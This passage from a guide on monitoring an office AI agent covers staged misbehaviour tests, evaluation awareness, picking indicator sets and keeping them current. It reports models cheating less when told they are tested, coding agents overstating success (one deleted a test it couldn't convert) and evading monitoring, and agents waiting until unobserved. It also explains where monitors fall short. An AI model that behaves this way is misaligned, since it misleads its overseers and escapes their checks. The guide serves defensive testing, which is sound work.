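The team should instead hold back every case of one type. It might tune the indicators on careless attachments, wrong recipients, workarounds and bulk copying, test them on planted instructions, and then repeat with a different type held back. A colleague who hasn't seen the indicators should also write cases of one more type, which the team shouldn't see until it has chosen its indicators.

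Published tests rarely check whether a detector notices kinds of fault that were absent from its training data. *TrajAD* held back a whole domain, in which agents act in simulated physical surroundings. A detector trained on the other domains had a macro-F1 of 83.1 there, almost the same as one trained on all domains (83.8), although it located the fault less often (38% of cases instead of 53%). This is good evidence that detection carries over to unfamiliar tasks. But the held-back domain contained the same three categories of fault as the training data, so the test couldn't show whether the detector would notice an unfamiliar kind.

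OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes limited internal use of a model trained for very long tasks. The model failed in new ways that the existing pre-release tests had not covered, and OpenAI paused access to it.

Holding back types can't remove this risk, because somebody still has to think of each type. Even if five held-back types were a random sample of everything that could go wrong, and the indicators caught all five, the indicators might still miss 45% of types.

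### When a model recognizes the test

The main objection to staged misbehavior is that it differs from real misbehavior. Testers write tidier requests than employees do, and their invented customers may have implausible names. The agent may also recognize that it is being tested and behave differently, a problem researchers call evaluation awareness.

How often models recognize that they are being tested depends heavily on the test and the measure. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) cites Anthropic's report that Claude Opus 4.7 mentioned being tested in roughly 9% of transcripts in one alignment test. Such remarks were extremely rare in the coding and game-like tasks of *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026). Both results are lower bounds, since a model can recognize a test without mentioning it.

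Measurements of a model's internals give higher figures. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that in 43% of audit transcripts, Anthropic's investigators found signs that Claude Mythos 5.2 treated the situation as a test and let this influence a choice. The figures for three earlier models were between 32% and 36%. Anthropic gave little indication of whether the choices became better or worse.

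Evidence on how agents' behavior differs between tests and real use is mixed. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared six models on long tasks in which the agent meets a warning, a restriction or an obstacle. All six made the right decision less often in tests than in comparable real use. Telling an agent that it was in a test made no significant difference. Telling it what the test measured had a large effect on its success rate, and the correct purpose shifted the rate in the opposite direction from an incorrect one.

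A newer model reacted more strongly in a small experiment. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) took a task that tempts agents to cheat and added a sentence at the start saying that the environment belonged to a benchmark of agent behavior. With that sentence, Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 7% of runs instead of 34%, while its predecessor, Fable 5.1, cheated in 53% instead of 57%. The experiment covered one task and took a couple of days, and peralice calls the result tentative. It may also fit Hsu and Arnesen's finding, because the sentence reveals that there is a test and hints at what the test measures.

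Other experiments have had mixed results. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding that reasoning models behave much the same whether or not they say they are being tested. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites work in which researchers adjusted models' internal awareness of a test. The effect on safety-related behavior varied in size and direction between models. The office team therefore can't apply a standard correction to its results, and a reassuring result for one model version may not hold for the next.

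The objection is weaker for tests of indicators than for tests of agents. When a tester plays out a leak, or edits one into an old run, the agent has no chance to behave better. The account numbers are in the file whether or not the agent recognizes the test, so the tester can still see whether the attachment limit is triggered. Recognition matters when the agent must misbehave by itself, as in an automated audit. An agent that recognizes the test could produce too few harmful runs to test the indicators. It could also write about being tested, and a monitor of its reasoning might respond to those remarks instead of the harm.

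The team can also make its staged runs harder to recognize as tests. When OpenAI asked GPT-5.2 to sort conversations into tests and real use, the model labeled as tests 5.4% of real traffic, 5.1% of replayed traffic, and nearly 100% of traditional tests made mostly of artificial examples. Real office requests with invented customer data are thus a better starting point than requests written from scratch.

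*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) offers an open tool that estimates how easily models can tell that a given test is a test. A simple in-house version needs 50 staged runs and 50 ordinary ones, each cut off before anything harmful happens. If a model can sort them much better than chance, the testers should ask it how it told them apart and remove the clues it names.

The office team could also check its indicators against real misbehavior by other agents. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) examined 8,600 real sessions with coding agents, some from a public dataset. Around 2% contained a severe case of overstating success and around 2% a severe case of evading monitoring, or roughly 170 sessions each. In one session, an agent said it had converted a set of tests after deleting one that it couldn't convert. The team could use such sessions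 to test the indicator that compares closing reports with logs, but not the indicators that concern customer data.

None of these replies covers an agent that waits until it is sure nobody is testing it. Staged runs can't reproduce the moment when such an agent would act, so the team can't estimate how often it would. The team can still test whether an alert fires when someone else performs the same action. This problem matters less for the leak in the running example, because an agent that attaches a file carelessly isn't waiting until nobody is testing it.

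### Choosing the office's first set

Suppose the team stages 50 harmful runs, ten of each of five types: careless attachments, messages to the wrong recipient, planted instructions, workarounds after a refusal, and bulk copying of customer records to a folder that contractors can open. It tests eight indicators, most of them from its list of candidates. A run counts as caught only if the indicator raises an alert before the irreversible step. The alert counts come from the old runs, and all the figures are invented.

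| Candidate | Cases caught | Median lead time | Alerts a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email judge: does the recipient need these data? | 23 | 0 steps | 8 |
| Working file with account numbers, when the request names an outsider | 14 | 1 step | 6 |
| More than ten account numbers attached to an outside email | 10 | 0 steps | 0.1 |
| Another route after a refusal | 9 | 1 step | 3 |
| Unrequested email after reading an outside document | 8 | 0 steps | 1 |
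| More than 500 customer records read in one run | 7 | 2 steps | 5 |
| Anomaly monitor, set to flag the most unusual 0.1% of runs | 5 | 1 step | 2 |
| Use of the fake payroll login | 0 | – | 0 |

A lead time of zero is enough for the email indicators, because the mail system can hold messages.

The team adds one indicator at a time. At each stage, it works out how many *new* cases each remaining candidate would catch, divides by the candidate's alerts per day, and picks the candidate with the highest result. Simply picking from the top of the table would waste alerts, because the email judge and the working-file indicator catch many of the same cases and would together use 14 of the 20 daily alerts.

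| Indicator added | New cases | New cases per daily alert | Total caught | Total alerts a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Account numbers attached to an outside email | 10 | 100 | 10 | 0.1 |
| Unrequested email after an outside document | 6 | 6 | 16 | 1.1 |
| Another route after a refusal | 9 | 3 | 25 | 4.1 |
| Anomaly monitor | 5 | 2.5 | 30 | 6.1 |
| Email judge | 10 | 1.25 | 40 | 14.1 |
| More than 500 customer records read | 3 | 0.6 | 43 | 19.1 |
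| *Not added:* working file with account numbers | 0 | 0 | 43 | 25.1 |

For example, in the second row, the indicator for unrequested emails catches eight cases. The attachment limit has already caught two of them, so the indicator adds six new cases and one alert a day.

The team drops the working-file indicator, even though it has the second-highest count in the first table and warns a step before the email. The other indicators catch all 14 of its cases, the earlier warning doesn't help while the mail system can hold messages, and keeping the indicator would push the total past 20. The software should keep logging the measurement without raising alerts. If the company moved to a mail system that couldn't hold messages, this indicator might become the most valuable of all.

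The team keeps the fake payroll login even though it caught none of the 50 staged cases. None of those cases involved an agent looking for someone else's password, which is the harm the login is meant to detect. It raised no alerts in 60,000 runs, it fired when a tester used it on purpose, and no other indicator is aimed at that harm. The team should be less lenient with an indicator that missed ten staged cases of the harm it was designed to detect.

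Adding the best remaining candidate each time doesn't always produce the best set. With eight candidates there are only 256 possible sets, so you can check them all in a spreadsheet. In this example, no set within the budget catches more than 43.

The last indicator is hardly worth adding, because it raises five more alerts a day and catches only three more cases. A team that wants to save four of its reviews for randomly chosen runs would stop at 14.1 alerts a day and catch 40 of the 50 cases. These counts give every case equal weight. If the company considers a bulk copy of its customer records ten times worse than a misdirected email, it can count each bulk copy as ten cases, and the limit on records read would then be added to the set much sooner.

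The team now tests the chosen set on the locked type, for which its colleague has staged ten runs. In each, the agent is asked to tidy a shared folder and overwrites current files with old versions. The set catches three of the ten, all through the anomaly monitor. This is a better guide to how the set will handle unforeseen misbehavior than the earlier 43 out of 50, which is also inflated because the team chose the set using those same cases. The result justifies the monitor's two alerts a day and gives the team a reason to make overwritten files recoverable. Once the team designs an indicator for overwriting, this type no longer counts as unseen, and the colleague has to create another.

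### Keeping the set up to date

The team should repeat the staged tests after every change to the model, its instructions or its tools. Played-out and edited runs mostly retest the monitors, so the team also needs to generate fresh runs with the new version, using replay and automated audits. Sixty cases can run overnight. The team should compare results case by case, because the total could stay at 43 despite five new misses and five new catches.

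Indicators that depend on an agent's written reasoning need the closest attention, because training can remove signs of misbehavior from that reasoning without removing the misbehavior. The AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) reports from pre-release tests that several properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening. An unchanged monitor may therefore detect a smaller share of misbehavior in a new version of an agent, even if that version is more capable.

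A tool change can matter as much as a new model. If the company adds a calendar tool, the agent can put customers' details in an invitation to an outsider. The attachment limit doesn't apply to invitations, so the company needs to stage separate cases for this leak.

The first real incident or near miss is the first evidence about real harm, and the team should use it to check the indicators:

1. Run every measurement over the trajectory step by step, including those the team dropped.
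2. Note which ones moved before the harmful action, how early, and how unusual those values are among the old runs.
3. Search the old runs for the same pattern, in case the incident wasn't the first.
4. Stage ten variations of the incident and add them to the test set. Keep the original as a test too.

Before restoring limited access to its long-running model, OpenAI similarly turned the new failures into tests, added monitoring of whole trajectories and gave users more control. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists recorded incidents among the material used to test the company's monitors, along with simulated attacks, audits of internal traffic and attempts by testers to defeat the monitoring.

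With only one incident to look back on, it is easy to mistake a coincidence for a warning sign. If the team checks 20 independent measurements, each unusual in 5% of ordinary runs, there is a 64% chance that at least one will look unusual in a run where nothing went wrong. A measurement that moved during the incident is therefore only a candidate for the next round of staged tests. If nothing moved, the incident probably broke an assumption that the team never wrote down, and the hazard analysis needs a new entry before the team adjusts any indicator thresholds.
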